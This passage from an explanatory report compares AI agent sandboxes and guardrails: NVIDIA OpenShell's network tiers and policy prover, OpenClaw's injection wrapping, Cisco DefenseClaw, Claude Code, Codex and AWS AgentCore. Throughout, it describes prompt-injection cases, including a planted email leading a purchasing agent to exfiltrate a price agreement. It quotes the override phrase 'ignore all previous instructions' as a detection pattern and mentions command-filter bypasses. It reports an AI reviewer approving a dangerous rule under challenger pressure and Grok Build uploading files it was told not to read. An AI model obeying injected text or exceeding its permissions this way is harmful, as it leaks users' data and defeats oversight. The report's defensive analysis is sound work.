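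Users can also make a preset read-only, so it allows only GET requests. Sending mail through Microsoft's API takes a POST request, so the agent should be able to fetch the eleven emails but not send the price agreement to anyone. It couldn't reply to suppliers either, and the employee would have to read the summary in OpenClaw.

Switching from Open to Balanced doesn't necessarily tighten every rule. Open places no limit on requests to GitHub's site for raw files, while Balanced permits only GET and HEAD. NVIDIA says reselecting Balanced's presets leaves the broader rule in place if a sandbox already has it, so the user has to remove it explicitly.

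### What the Personal tier gives up

Personal is a recent addition. In May 2026, NVIDIA's *Network Policies* listed only the other three tiers.

Its main rule lets every program in the sandbox connect to any hostname on ports 80 and 443, the standard ports for web traffic. OpenShell doesn't restrict the method, path or content of these connections, and they don't have to carry web traffic. NVIDIA states that an agent can send workspace data, or any credentials visible in the sandbox, to any reachable service without an approval prompt.

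The limit to two ports hardly hinders an attacker, who can run a server on port 443. Suppose the stranger's email tells the purchasing agent to upload the price agreement to the stranger's website. Under the other three tiers, OpenShell would block the connection because the site isn't on the list, and an operator would see the request. Personal would let the upload through without asking anyone. The rule also allows connections to private addresses, so the agent can reach web services on the company's internal network.

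OpenShell still blocks the cloud metadata service, as well as other ports unless another rule permits them. The file and process limits and key protection also remain. But an injected instruction can make the agent send out anything it can read, which is most of what egress control is supposed to prevent.

NVIDIA recommends Personal only for trusted workloads with trusted prompts and data. But the main reason to choose Personal is to let an agent browse freely, and an agent that reads arbitrary web pages is not working with trusted data. NVIDIA itself tells users to assume that any web page or downloaded package can trigger outside traffic.

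Users can't undo the choice in an existing sandbox, so they have to create a new one under another tier. NemoClaw doesn't let them remove the rule because it has already replaced the narrower web rules.

### Approving a new destination

Suppose one of the genuine suppliers links to a price list on its website, and the agent, running under Restricted, tries to download it. OpenShell blocks the connection, logs it and adds it to a list of pending requests in a terminal program. According to NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests*, the operator sees the host, the port and the program that made the request, along with the method and path if available. The operator can press one key to approve the request, another to reject it, or a third to approve everything on the list after a confirmation.

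Claude Duet shows its users more than this, because they see the content of a proposed action as well as its destination. An OpenShell operator may recognise the supplier's domain, but the listed details don't include the file the agent is trying to send or the email that prompted the request.

An approval can also permit more than the operator intended. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* explains that OpenShell drafts a rule from the host, port and program in the blocked requests. OpenShell can limit the rule to particular methods and paths only if it has samples of the web requests themselves. Otherwise the rule covers the whole host, so approving one download could also permit uploads.

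Operators can let the agent draft narrower rules, although this is off by default. In NVIDIA's example, the agent asks for permission to update files in one documentation folder on GitHub. It gives a reason, but NVIDIA tells developers to judge the rule and treat the reason as supporting context. That is sensible because a misled agent may give a convincing reason for doing what an attacker wants.

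NVIDIA's documents give different answers about how long an approval lasts. According to the June 2026 edition of NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests*, an approval lasted until the sandbox stopped. By August, NVIDIA had changed this to the lifetime of the sandbox, but the current network reference still refers to "the session". The NemoClaw security guide and NVIDIA's OpenShell guide both support the longer period given in the previous section, so operators should plan for approvals to last until someone destroys the sandbox.

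Even that may understate how long approvals last, because NVIDIA also says that NemoClaw's "rebuild" and "clone" operations keep the current policy, including changes made through the approval screen. To clear all old approvals, the operator has to destroy the sandbox and go through setup again. Old approvals are riskiest for hosts that serve files from many different customers, because the agent can fetch anything an attacker places there.

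### OpenClaw's handling of injected instructions

NemoClaw has no injection detection of its own. NVIDIA's *OpenClaw Security Controls Beyond NemoClaw's Scope* says NemoClaw leaves all application-level security to OpenClaw. It also says OpenClaw "detects and neutralizes" injection attempts before they reach the agent, but OpenClaw's developers claim much less.

OpenClaw searches incoming text for known phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions". It also removes invisible characters and converts lookalike brackets to ordinary ones, then places text from web pages, emails and other outside sources between two markers, usually with a warning to the model that the content is untrusted. The markers contain a random string, so an attacker can't predict the closing marker and write a fake one to make the rest of the text look trusted.

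OpenClaw also protects people who run their own models. Some of these models use special markers to show where the system prompt or a user's message begins. A copy of such a marker in an email could make the text after it look like a system prompt, so OpenClaw removes the common markers from outside content. Hosted providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do their own filtering.

These cleaning steps block particular tricks whatever the model does, but the wrapping works only if the model heeds the warning. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, which follows a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, rates the remaining risk from indirect injection as high because the model may ignore the wrapper. It rates the risk from direct injection as critical, with the note "detection only, no blocking". The November 2026 edition left both ratings unchanged.

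openskynet, a fork of OpenClaw, is an example of detection without blocking. According to a comment in its *external-content.ts*, the program logs suspicious phrases for monitoring and still processes the content. Its 14 patterns cover phrases such as text posing as a system message and orders to delete all emails. The paragraph in the purchasing department's eleventh email, which asks in ordinary words for a price agreement, would probably match none of them, and even a match would only produce a log entry. NVIDIA's word "neutralizes" is therefore too strong, and a company shouldn't expect NemoClaw to remove injected instructions.

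OpenClaw's developers also recommend that users set up a separate "reader" agent, with no tools or only read-only ones, to read untrusted mail and pass a summary to the main agent. The stranger's paragraph then reaches an agent that can't send anything out, although an instruction could still survive in the summary. The user also has to restrict which agents the reader can message, because OpenClaw lets every agent message every other agent by default. Giving each incoming Gmail message its own session isn't enough, because the agent in that session keeps its usual tools and permissions.

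NemoClaw does fill another gap in OpenClaw. The November threat model's list of things to build still includes an allowlist for the web addresses that the agent fetches. NemoClaw already provides one at the network level, except under Personal.

### Cisco's DefenseClaw

Companies that want a scanner can add one from another vendor. Cisco, for example, offers DefenseClaw, which it describes as a layer for running OpenShell and Cisco's own scanners together. Cisco's *Overview* lists connectors for nine agent products, including OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex.

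Cisco's DefenseClaw scans skills, plugins and tool servers when a user installs them through its own command. Users can also copy a skill into place by hand, so the program monitors the relevant folders for changes.

While the agent runs, a proxy between OpenClaw and the model provider scans prompts for injected instructions. At each step, OpenClaw sends the model the text gathered so far, so a prompt can include emails and tool results as well as the user's request. A plugin inside OpenClaw also checks tool calls before they run. In the purchasing example, DefenseClaw could catch the planted paragraph in the prompt or, if it missed that, the attempt to send the file.

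Whether it stops either one depends on its mode. In "observe" mode it only logs what it finds, as OpenShell's audit mode does. In "action" mode it can block findings that it rates high or critical, and operators can also have it ask a person.

The public evidence for DefenseClaw is mostly demonstrations. In one, Cisco used a poisoned note to push the model towards an unsafe action, and a malicious tool server that tried to read fake cloud credentials, run a command and fetch internal settings. DefenseClaw blocked these attempts. Cisco chose the attacks, so the demonstration doesn't measure how often the scanner would miss a reworded instruction or block a harmless email. Cisco says DefenseClaw doesn't prove that an interaction is free of risk, and recommends combining it with sandboxing, narrow credentials and human review in high-risk deployments.

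NVIDIA notes that scanning tool calls can miss what a program writes directly to a file, and that pattern matching doesn't detect encoded passwords.

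## OpenShell's policy prover: checking what a policy permits

An OpenShell policy tends to grow while the agent works. NVIDIA (2026) notes that an agent that runs for hours may download code, build its own tools and ask for further privileges, and that every request an operator approves adds to the policy. The policy prover works out what the resulting policy permits and compares it with a boundary the company has set. It either proves that the permissions stay within that boundary or reports an action that falls outside it.

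### Why reading the change is not enough

A reviewer usually sees one proposed rule but has to judge what it will allow in combination with everything already in place. Suppose a rule lets curl, a common program for sending web requests, update files through GitHub's API. In a sandbox without a GitHub token, the rule does little because GitHub rejects anonymous updates. If an operator later attaches a token for some other job, the unchanged rule lets the agent change repositories, even though neither adding the rule nor attaching the token looks dangerous by itself.

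*Policy Prover*, a third-party guide, gives other examples of rules that interact badly, such as a wildcard port range that makes an allowlist permissive. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that repeated requests can also make reviewers less careful.

A company could test a policy with sample requests, but the number of possible requests is unlimited. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) adds that an AI agent may write a policy that fits the existing tests too closely and fails on other inputs. In response, Google released a framework that checks rules written in Google's Common Expression Language using Z3, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas. OpenShell's prover also uses Z3.

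### How a solver looks for a counterexample

A satisfiability solver looks for values that make a formula true. For example, it can satisfy "A or B, and not A" by making A false and B true. If someone adds "and not B", no combination works, and the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable.

Two statements have four combinations of true and false, few enough to check by hand, but a hundred have about 10³⁰, too many for a solver to try one at a time. Instead, the solver picks a value for one statement, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It also records the cause of the contradiction so it can skip every other combination with the same flaw.

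Z3 can handle numbers and text as well as true and false, so a formula can require that a port equals 443 or that a path begins with a certain folder. To prove a claim, a user gives Z3 the claim's negation and has it search for values that make the negation true. If Z3 shows that none exist, the claim holds in every case. If it finds some, they are a counterexample. Z3 may also return "unknown", which neither proves nor disproves the claim.

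Access policies fit this method well. A web request has a program, a host, a port, a method and a path, and each rule is a set of conditions on them. If a policy permits whatever matches at least one rule, it is simply all the rules joined by "or". The boundary can take the same form. The question "does the policy permit anything outside the boundary?" then becomes a search for a request r that the policy P permits and the boundary B does not:

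P(r) and not B(r)

Suppose a company called Acme keeps its purchasing handbook in a GitHub repository. The current policy lets an agent read the repository through gh, and the agent has proposed a second rule so that it can update files. Acme's security team has decided that agents may read all the company's repositories but write only to the handbook's docs folder. The program, host and port are the same throughout, which leaves the method and the path:

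| | Method | Path begins with |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rule | GET | /repos/acme/handbook/ |
| Proposed rule | PUT | /repos/acme/handbook/contents/ |
| Boundary for reading | GET | /repos/acme/ |
| Boundary for writing | PUT | /repos/acme/handbook/contents/docs/ |

The existing rule matches only GET requests whose paths begin with /repos/acme/handbook/. Every such path also begins with /repos/acme/, so the boundary permits these requests and the existing rule yields no counterexample.

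The proposed rule matches only PUT requests, and the boundary permits these only if the path continues into the docs folder. Z3 therefore looks for a path that begins with /repos/acme/handbook/contents/ but doesn't continue with docs/. One such path is /repos/acme/handbook/contents/prices.md, so the formula is satisfiable. From this solution, the reviewer can see that the new policy would let gh overwrite the price list.

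Now suppose the agent narrows its proposal to /repos/acme/handbook/contents/docs/suppliers/. Every path that begins this way is inside the docs folder, so no request can satisfy the formula. This proves containment for all possible paths, including ones nobody would think to test.

Cloud companies used such proofs before agents became common. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) cites earlier work at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on policies for EC2 (rented servers), S3 (file storage) and IAM (account permissions). According to Software Engineering Daily's *Formal Methods as Agent Guardrails*, Byron Cook founded the company's Automated Reasoning Group more than a decade ago. On 1 December 2026, AWS introduced Greenlight, an automated reasoning tool that IT Brew's *AI agents in the tech stack need a diversity of management tactics* describes as using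 mathematical proofs to predict the possible consequences of agents' decisions.

### From a refused request to a new rule

OpenShell's policy advisor, an optional feature that lets an agent draft its own rules, comes into play when the proxy refuses a request. For example, if gh tries to update a file and the policy allows only reading, the proxy returns an error that lists the program, host, port, method and path, and points the agent to instructions for proposing a change. The agent can look up its current policy and recent refusals at an address that exists only inside the sandbox.

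The agent then submits a rule in a fixed format, as in NVIDIA's example of the documentation folder. A proposal can't open access to private addresses inside the company's network. A developer has to permit those separately.

In the version that NVIDIA documented in May 2026, a developer outside the sandbox approved or rejected every proposal. The developer can give a reason for rejecting a rule, such as that it should cover only the docs folder, and the agent can then draft a narrower one. After an approval, the agent retries its request.

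That month, zredlined (2026), in *feat(policy): add agentic approval loop*, proposed running the prover before anyone decides. The name is the GitHub account of Alex Watson, who wrote the article cited above. In this draft, the gateway adds the proposed rule to the current policy, along with any access that attached services bring with them. The prover then asks four questions about the change:

- Could a program reach the range of addresses that includes the cloud metadata service?
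- Could a program whose traffic the proxy can't inspect, such as ssh, reach a host for which the sandbox has a credential?
- Would a program gain credentialed access to a host and port that it couldn't reach before?
- Would a program that already has credentialed access to a host gain a new HTTP method there?

If any of these questions gets a new "yes", the proposal goes to a person along with the finding. If none does and the operator has turned on automatic approval, the gateway approves the rule in about a second. Automatic approval is off by default, so unless the operator turns it on, a person decides on every proposal regardless of what the prover finds.

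zredlined posted a trial run from 28 May in which a Codex agent needed two new permissions. The first was to download a public file from GitHub, and the gateway approved it automatically. The second was to write a file to a repository with curl, which the prover flagged as new access with a credential. The proposal named only curl, but the prover reported that Codex itself would gain the access too. A reviewer who read just the proposal could easily have missed that. No person reviewed this one, because the demonstration script gave the approval, and the agent wrote its file a few seconds later.

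The four questions are mostly about credentials, which leaves a serious gap in automatic mode. Suppose the stranger's email persuades the purchasing agent to propose a rule for sending POST requests to the stranger's website. The sandbox has no credential for that site, so the answer to all four questions is no. Under the draft's rules, the gateway would approve the proposal, and the agent could upload the price agreement. The proof would be correct, but the four questions don't cover whether data can leave the sandbox. The first version of the prover, which zredlined (2026) submitted in April, did check for this.

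The questions also don't cover paths. If gh is already allowed to update files in one repository, a rule that lets it update files in another adds no new host or method.

Approvals last as long as the sandbox, so a reviewer who accepts a broad rule is approving everything the agent might later do under it. In its own sandboxing guidance, NVIDIA recommends asking the user each time an action would violate the agent's isolation controls, and calls approving once for many uses inadequate.

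### Checking against a maximum policy

A containment check like Acme's would close both gaps if the boundary listed the permitted destinations and paths. In June, *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness prover* (zredlined, 2026) prototyped this check. A security team writes a maximum policy, and the prover checks whether a candidate policy permits any action outside it. A candidate that allowed access to the stranger's website would fail, whether or not the sandbox had a credential for the site.

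The prototype describes each action by its program, host, port, type of connection, method and path. It translates wildcards in paths and program names into text patterns that Z3 can analyze. It also distinguishes connections that the proxy inspects from raw connections, which can carry any request to the host. A boundary that permits only certain web requests therefore doesn't cover a raw connection to the same host. This should catch a policy entry where the operator has left out the protocol field.

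In June the prototype couldn't yet represent several parts of the policy language, including rules that deny requests, conditions on query parameters, GraphQL operations and MCP tools. If a policy uses any of these, the prototype reports it as unsupported and doesn't approve it. This is safe, but it limits how much a company can automate. The prototype could not have approved NVIDIA's example policy, which gives an agent read-write access to GitHub but uses deny rules to stop it from reviewing pull requests.

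zredlined also experimented with a "narrowness budget" for proposals. The maximum policy may allow an agent to write to forty repositories, but an agent that needs to correct one page shouldn't get access to all of them. The prover checks what a proposal adds to the current policy and gives the addition a score. Permission for an exact path costs little and can fit within a small budget, while a broad wildcard costs more and can trigger a review. Replacing inspected web access with a raw connection is expensive, because the policy can then no longer limit methods and paths.

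The draft called the approach sound for the parts of the policy it covered and treated the rest as engineering work. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* now presents the prover as one of the product's four main components. It limits the claim to "modeled permissions", including those added by attached services. The results are meant as evidence for human and AI reviewers, who still have to decide whether a change makes sense.

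### NVIDIA's test with an AI reviewer

NVIDIA has tested using an AI model to review the proposals. Biometric Update reports that the experiment lasted nine hours, split into ten 30-minute sessions and two two-hour sessions. Challenger agents tried to get write access to a protected GitHub repository. The AI reviewer made one serious error in 416 decisions, approving a malformed proposal that included write permission. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and the challengers wrote nothing to the repository.

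The published account doesn't identify which check rejected the policy. It may have been the prover, but OpenShell also rejects policies for simpler reasons, and "malformed" could refer to one of those. The result therefore supports having a check after the reviewer, but doesn't specifically support using formal proofs.

One mistake in 416 decisions is a rate of about 0.24%. If the decisions were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 1.3%. Interpreting this rate requires knowing how many of the 416 proposals were dangerous and how obvious the danger was, since rejecting ten subtly dangerous requests is better evidence of a good reviewer than rejecting a hundred obviously bad ones. It also requires knowing how many harmless proposals the reviewer rejected, because refusing everything would also have kept the repository safe.

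The second check had to stop only one mistaken approval, so a check that catches half of such mistakes would have had an even chance of producing the same result. The twelve sessions without a protected write are also weak evidence, because even if challengers succeeded in one session out of five, there would be about a 7% chance of twelve failures in a row. NVIDIA also designed the test itself, around one kind of goal. The experiment shows that an AI reviewer can approve a dangerous rule under pressure and that OpenShell can stop such a rule before an agent uses it, but a company can't use it to estimate a failure rate for its own agents.

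### What a proof doesn't cover

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes the property people want, the specification that describes the system, the software that implements it, and the real world. Each step from one to the next can introduce an error that a proof about the specification won't reveal.

The boundary itself may be wrong. If Acme's security team limited writes to /repos/acme/ when it meant only the docs folder, the prover would correctly report that a rule allowing the price list to be overwritten stays within bounds. People have to review the boundary as carefully as they would the policy. Much of the practical benefit is that the boundary has fewer lines and they can review it once, without an agent waiting for an answer.

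The prover also does not account for what a service does after it receives a request. Suppose Acme's public website automatically publishes everything in the handbook's docs folder. An agent with permission to write only to that folder could then publish the price agreement by writing it there. The proof would remain valid because the request uses a permitted method and path.

A proof about a policy helps only if OpenShell enforces the policy as the prover models it. The proxy and the prover must interpret wildcards the same way, and a bug in either could let through a request that the proof excludes. A proof that an entry is read-only also helps little while the entry is in audit mode, as in the npm example.

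Even with a sound boundary and flawless software, an agent can misuse the access it has been given. The purchasing agent, for example, could email the price agreement to a stranger. Preventing that takes a policy on the tool call itself, such as those Amazon offers. Containment also applies to only one request at a time, so it doesn't detect harm that comes from reading a file in one permitted step and sending it out in another.

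## Claude Code and Codex: sandboxes built into coding agents

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, have built-in sandboxes that a developer can use without installing OpenShell. The sandboxes limit the commands the agent runs on the developer's computer. Both companies present them partly as a way to make the agent ask permission less often.

### Approval fatigue

A coding agent may run dozens of commands in an hour to search files, install packages and run tests. If it has to ask before each one, the developer must keep returning to the screen to approve them and may stop reading the requests, as NVIDIA warns. This approval fatigue may partly explain the poor results of Anthropic's paid testers.

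With a sandbox, the developer approves a boundary once and the agent works inside it without asking. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists reduced approval fatigue as the first reason to use one. When Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025, it reported 84% fewer permission prompts in internal use.

Anthropic counted prompts, not attacks, so that figure measures convenience and doesn't show how many harmful commands the sandbox would have blocked. Developers may read the remaining prompts more carefully, but the figure doesn't show that either. The reduction also depends on a setting, because Claude Code runs most sandboxed commands without asking in "auto-allow" mode but still asks about them in regular mode.

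### Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Once a developer turns it on, the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits on the shell commands Claude runs and every process they start. On macOS, Claude Code uses Seatbelt, a built-in sandbox framework. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, an open-source tool that gives a process a restricted view of the machine. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside Microsoft's Linux environment.

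Sandboxed commands can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any other folders the developer adds. By default they can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credential files to protect, so the developer has to name them or turn on a broader setting that blocks reads from the home directory.

The list of permitted domains starts empty. A sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each hostname against the list. Programs that ignore the proxy, such as most database drivers, can't connect at all. When a command needs a new domain, Claude Code prompts the developer, who can allow it for the session or permanently. In auto mode, Claude instead lists the hosts a command needs, a separate model reviews them, and its approval covers only that command.

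Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to repair a downloaded project, and a file in it contains an injected instruction to upload the developer's SSH key, which gives access to other machines. Under the default rules, a sandboxed command could read the key but couldn't send it to the attacker's server without further approval, because the server isn't on the list of allowed domains. But if the developer had already allowed github.com, the command might be able to post the key there.

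OpenShell can distinguish reading from posting because its proxy decrypts requests. Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt them by default and relies on the hostname the program supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to exploit this to reach hosts outside the allowlist. An experimental setting lets the proxy decrypt traffic to replace a placeholder with a real key, as OpenShell does, but it doesn't add content filtering.

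File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic points out that an agent with unrestricted network access could leak SSH keys, while one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

### What runs outside it

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, so a sandbox rule that hides a folder doesn't stop the Read tool from opening files in it. Local MCP servers run with the developer's full access, as do hooks, commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, such as when the user submits a prompt.

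Developers can also exempt programs that don't work in the sandbox, such as Docker. An exempt command has no file or network limits. If it acts on a file in the project folder, Claude can edit that file and then run the command, so Anthropic recommends keeping exemptions narrow.

When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. In manual mode, the developer normally sees a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed. But if the developer has a rule that always allows the command, the rule also approves the retry, and no prompt appears. A developer who wrote the rule to save time on ordinary commands may not expect this.

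On Linux, Claude Code by default runs its commands without a sandbox if the bubblewrap package isn't installed.

### Codex's sandbox

Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands start without network access and can write only in the workspace (the current folder and temporary folders). Codex asks before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. The sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS, and bubblewrap with a seccomp filter on Linux.

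Turning on network access lets commands reach any destination unless the user also enables a proxy with domain rules. The proxy permits only the outside destinations the user lists, and it blocks hostnames that resolve to private addresses even if they match the list. Web search works separately and by default returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, which reduces the agent's exposure to text planted on live pages. OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

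Users can make the file rules stricter. OpenAI's *Permissions* documents a newer beta system of reusable rule sets. It includes one that blocks reads outside the workspace, except for files that common tools need, and another that hides files whose names end in ".env", where developers often keep keys.

MCP servers, connected apps, browser tools and actions approved to run outside the sandbox have their own controls. The user normally gives these approvals but can delegate them to a reviewer agent. The reviewer denies actions it rates as critical and requires evidence of the user's authorisation for high-risk ones. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. The reviewer can make mistakes, like the AI reviewer in NVIDIA's test.

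Codex is also stricter about rules it can't enforce. If Seatbelt can't apply the selected policy, Codex doesn't run the command. On Linux, it rejects combinations of file rules that the machine doesn't support.

### NVIDIA's three mandatory controls

In January 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, published a list of controls for coding agents. The team considers three of them mandatory.

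An agent should connect only to known-good destinations. Otherwise, an injected instruction can make it leak source code and keys, or open a connection that lets an attacker control the machine.

A coding agent should not write outside the workspace, because some files elsewhere, such as a terminal's startup script, run automatically. An agent that changes one of these files can get code to run later, outside the sandbox. An attacker could also redirect sensitive data by altering the settings of a program such as Git.

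The agent should not change its own configuration files, wherever they are stored, because they can define hooks and MCP servers that often run outside the sandbox. A changed file in a shared repository can affect everyone who copies the project. NVIDIA wants this ban to hold even if the user approves the change, so that a person has to edit the file directly.

| NVIDIA's control | Claude Code with its sandbox on | Codex in its default mode |
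|---|---|---|
| Connections only to known-good destinations | Permitted list starts empty; new domains need approval | Network off; commands that need it require approval |
| No writes outside the workspace | Blocked for shell commands; file tools follow permission rules | Blocked for commands; edits elsewhere need approval |
| No writes to configuration files | Blocked for shell commands, including settings, hooks, skills and MCP configuration | The .git, .codex and .agents folders are read-only |

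Both products come close to meeting the list, although Claude Code does so only after someone turns on its sandbox. In ordinary settings, neither fully meets the rule on configuration files, because a developer can approve running a command outside the sandbox, where the files aren't protected. Claude Code has a strict mode that prevents retrying commands outside the sandbox.

The two companies' lists of protected paths also don't name a project's instruction files for coding agents, such as CLAUDE.md. NVIDIA includes these files because an attacker who changes one can influence the agent's behaviour for a long time.

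NVIDIA recommends, but does not require, that companies block reads outside the workspace and sandbox the whole coding environment, including hooks and MCP servers. Claude Code does neither of these by default.

### Why filtering the text of a command is weaker

Coding agents often have rules that match the wording of a command. A developer might let Claude Code run "npm test" without asking but require approval for any command that begins with "git push". These rules are useful for deciding when to ask for approval, but NVIDIA considers them insufficient as a security boundary.

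The agent platform applies such a rule before the command starts, and only to the command text the model has written. The command "npm test", for example, runs whatever the project's test files contain. If one of those files includes harmful code, the command text is still the same, and once the tests start, the platform can't monitor or control the programs they launch.

Limits enforced by the kernel, as in OpenShell, also cover those programs and don't depend on using the command line to predict what a program will do.

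*GuardFall Flaw Hits 10 of 11 Popular Open-Source AI Agents* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Adversa AI's June 2026 survey, *GuardFall*, found a structural gap that lets attackers bypass the command filters in ten of the eleven open-source agents it covered. The exception was Continue.

Text matching is safer when a failed match leaves the stricter rule in force, as it does with Claude Code's list of commands exempt from the sandbox. A script that calls Docker internally doesn't match an exemption for Docker, so it stays in the sandbox. This may annoy the developer, but it gives the script no extra access.

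### Setting the rules for a whole company

Administrators can require Claude Code's sandbox through managed settings, which override a developer's choices. Anthropic's sample configuration turns the sandbox on, makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, and prevents it from retrying commands outside the sandbox.

Lists are harder to control than on-off settings because Claude Code combines the administrator's entries with the developer's. Administrators can lock the lists of permitted domains and readable folders, but not those of exempt commands or writable folders. A developer can therefore still exempt a program from the sandbox on a machine where the company requires it.

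A repository can contain Claude Code settings too, and a stranger may have written them. Once an administrator disables the retries, Claude Code 2.1.285 or later also ignores repository settings that would loosen the sandbox.

Administrators can list the Codex rule sets that employees may choose. Codex then blocks all others, including any that OpenAI adds in future versions. Internally, OpenAI allows only the two modes that keep the sandbox on and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

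GitHub has added similar controls to its coding agent, Copilot. GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026) describes a settings file that a company keeps in one of its repositories. Copilot fetches the file when a user signs in and refreshes it every hour. In October, GitHub (2026) made a local sandbox generally available on Windows, macOS and Linux. Companies can require it with rules that developers cannot weaken.

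### Policies that fail silently

An error in a central settings file can affect every developer at once. GitHub released a validator for Copilot's managed settings on 25 September 2026 because malformed JSON and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced", according to *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, an article by the consultancy Convective. The settings file is written in JSON, and one misplaced comma can make it unreadable. Developers soon complain when a rule blocks too much, but they have no reason to notice when one stops working.

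Smaller mistakes can also go unnoticed. If Claude Code can't parse an IPv6 address on its list of forbidden destinations, that entry blocks nothing. On Linux, a developer can give Claude Code a pattern that identifies the secret part of a file, so that commands read a placeholder instead of the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, commands can by default read the real file. Claude Code's diagnostic command reports some errors of this kind.

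The Copilot app handles one common failure well. Its sandboxed shell, introduced in September, stops with an error if the operating system can't enforce the requested policy (GitHub, 2026). But the sandbox is off by default here too, so a company that wants this protection has to require it.

The agent may not have loaded the rules even if the file is valid. Convective recommends checking them in a new session after each change, then having the agent try to open a forbidden folder, contact a blocked domain and use a credential it shouldn't have. A company can script these tests and rerun them after every update.

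*Network Enforcement Demo*, a workshop exercise for Docker's sandboxes, tests network rules with three requests from inside the sandbox. The first goes to a permitted destination, the second to a forbidden one, and the third to one that no rule mentions. Only the first should succeed. If it fails too, the sandbox may have no connection, and the other two failures are little evidence that the policy works. The third request checks that the sandbox denies by default. *AI Agent Governance*, by Roy and Narang, extends this approach to file rules.

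To test Claude Code's sandbox, Anthropic suggests asking Claude to create a file in the home directory, which should fail. Claude has to run the command, because commands that the developer types usually run outside the sandbox. If the developer accepts an offer to retry, the file will appear even though the sandbox works.

### Built-in and external sandboxes

In July 2026, a researcher known as Cereblab intercepted the traffic of Grok Build, another coding agent, and found it uploading the user's repository in the background. Roy and Narang report that about 5.1 GiB of a 12 GB test repository had been uploaded when the recording stopped, and the upload was still running. In a follow-up test, the upload included files that Cereblab had told the agent not to read. According to Cereblab's timeline, Grok Build stopped uploading whole repositories on 13 July, after a change on the company's servers.

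The agent's own program made this upload, so a sandbox limited to shell commands would not have covered it. A sandbox around the whole program could have blocked it if Google Cloud Storage, where the data went, wasn't on the allowlist.

Anthropic gives similar advice for Claude Code. A company that wants file tools, hooks and MCP servers behind the same boundary as shell commands has to run the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or the open-source package that the built-in sandbox is based on. NVIDIA prefers virtual machines because they don't share the host's kernel.

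External sandboxes can also give administrators firmer control. Under Docker's *Governance*, a company's rules replace a developer's local rules entirely, whereas Claude Code merges many of its lists. Governance requires a separate paid subscription. Docker argues that agents move from laptops to build servers and production, and that a policy should apply in all of these places. Docker sells the product it is arguing for, but the point is fair for companies whose agents do move between these environments.

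Anthropic notes that an outer boundary still doesn't stop leaks through permitted connections. OpenAI warns that if someone runs Codex in a container with Codex's own sandbox off, a malicious project can steal whatever is in the container, including Codex's credentials. Keeping both sandboxes can be difficult because bubblewrap may not start inside a container. Claude Code has a setting that works around this, but Anthropic says it considerably weakens the inner sandbox.

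The built-in sandbox is a reasonable choice for a developer working on trusted projects, because it takes little effort and the agent can ask for more access when it needs it. A company that runs agents unattended on strangers' code has good reason to isolate the whole agent program.

Either way, the agent can still change the project. OpenAI advises treating changes to scripts, build steps and package hooks as sensitive, because another tool or person may later run them outside the sandbox. An injected instruction could lead the agent to add harmful code without contacting a forbidden server or touching a protected file, so someone has to review the changes before running them elsewhere.

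## Amazon's AgentCore and recent research: policies on individual tool calls

OpenShell's network rules can't distinguish the purchasing agent emailing a summary to the employee from it emailing a price agreement to a stranger. The tool call shows the difference because it includes the tool's name and the arguments the model chose, including the recipient and the attachment. If the platform adds a verified record of who is using the agent, a policy engine can allow the email to the employee and refuse the one to the stranger.

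Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers such an engine, called Policy, in Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS launched Policy at its 2025 re:Invent conference, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the full release in March, in thirteen AWS regions.

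### Where AgentCore checks a call

An agent on AgentCore calls its tools through a gateway, using MCP. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the gateway intercepts each call and checks it against the company's policies before the tool runs. Once an administrator attaches a policy engine, the gateway denies any call that no policy allows.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains why AgentCore checks tool calls at a gateway outside the agent and its tools. Checks inside each tool's code are more robust than a system prompt, but hard to audit once they are spread over many tools. A single checkpoint is easier to review. However, it covers only calls that go through the gateway. An agent that also has a command line might send mail without using the email tool, so the company still needs a sandbox or network rules to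 block that route.

When an agent requests the list of available tools, the gateway leaves out any that the current policies would always deny. AWS argues that a model can't try to use a tool it doesn't know about. An email containing injected instructions could still name the tool, but the gateway would deny the call.

The policy engine gets the user's identity and attributes, such as a role, from a signed login token that the model can't alter. It gets the tool call's arguments from the model, so a policy can limit them but can't verify that they are true. One of AWS's sample rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but takes that date from the arguments. A misled model could get an older order refunded by supplying a recent date, unless the refund tool looks up the real one.

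The token may identify a person or an account set up for the agent. If every employee uses the agent through one shared account, the policy can't give them different rights.

### Permit and forbid rules in Cedar

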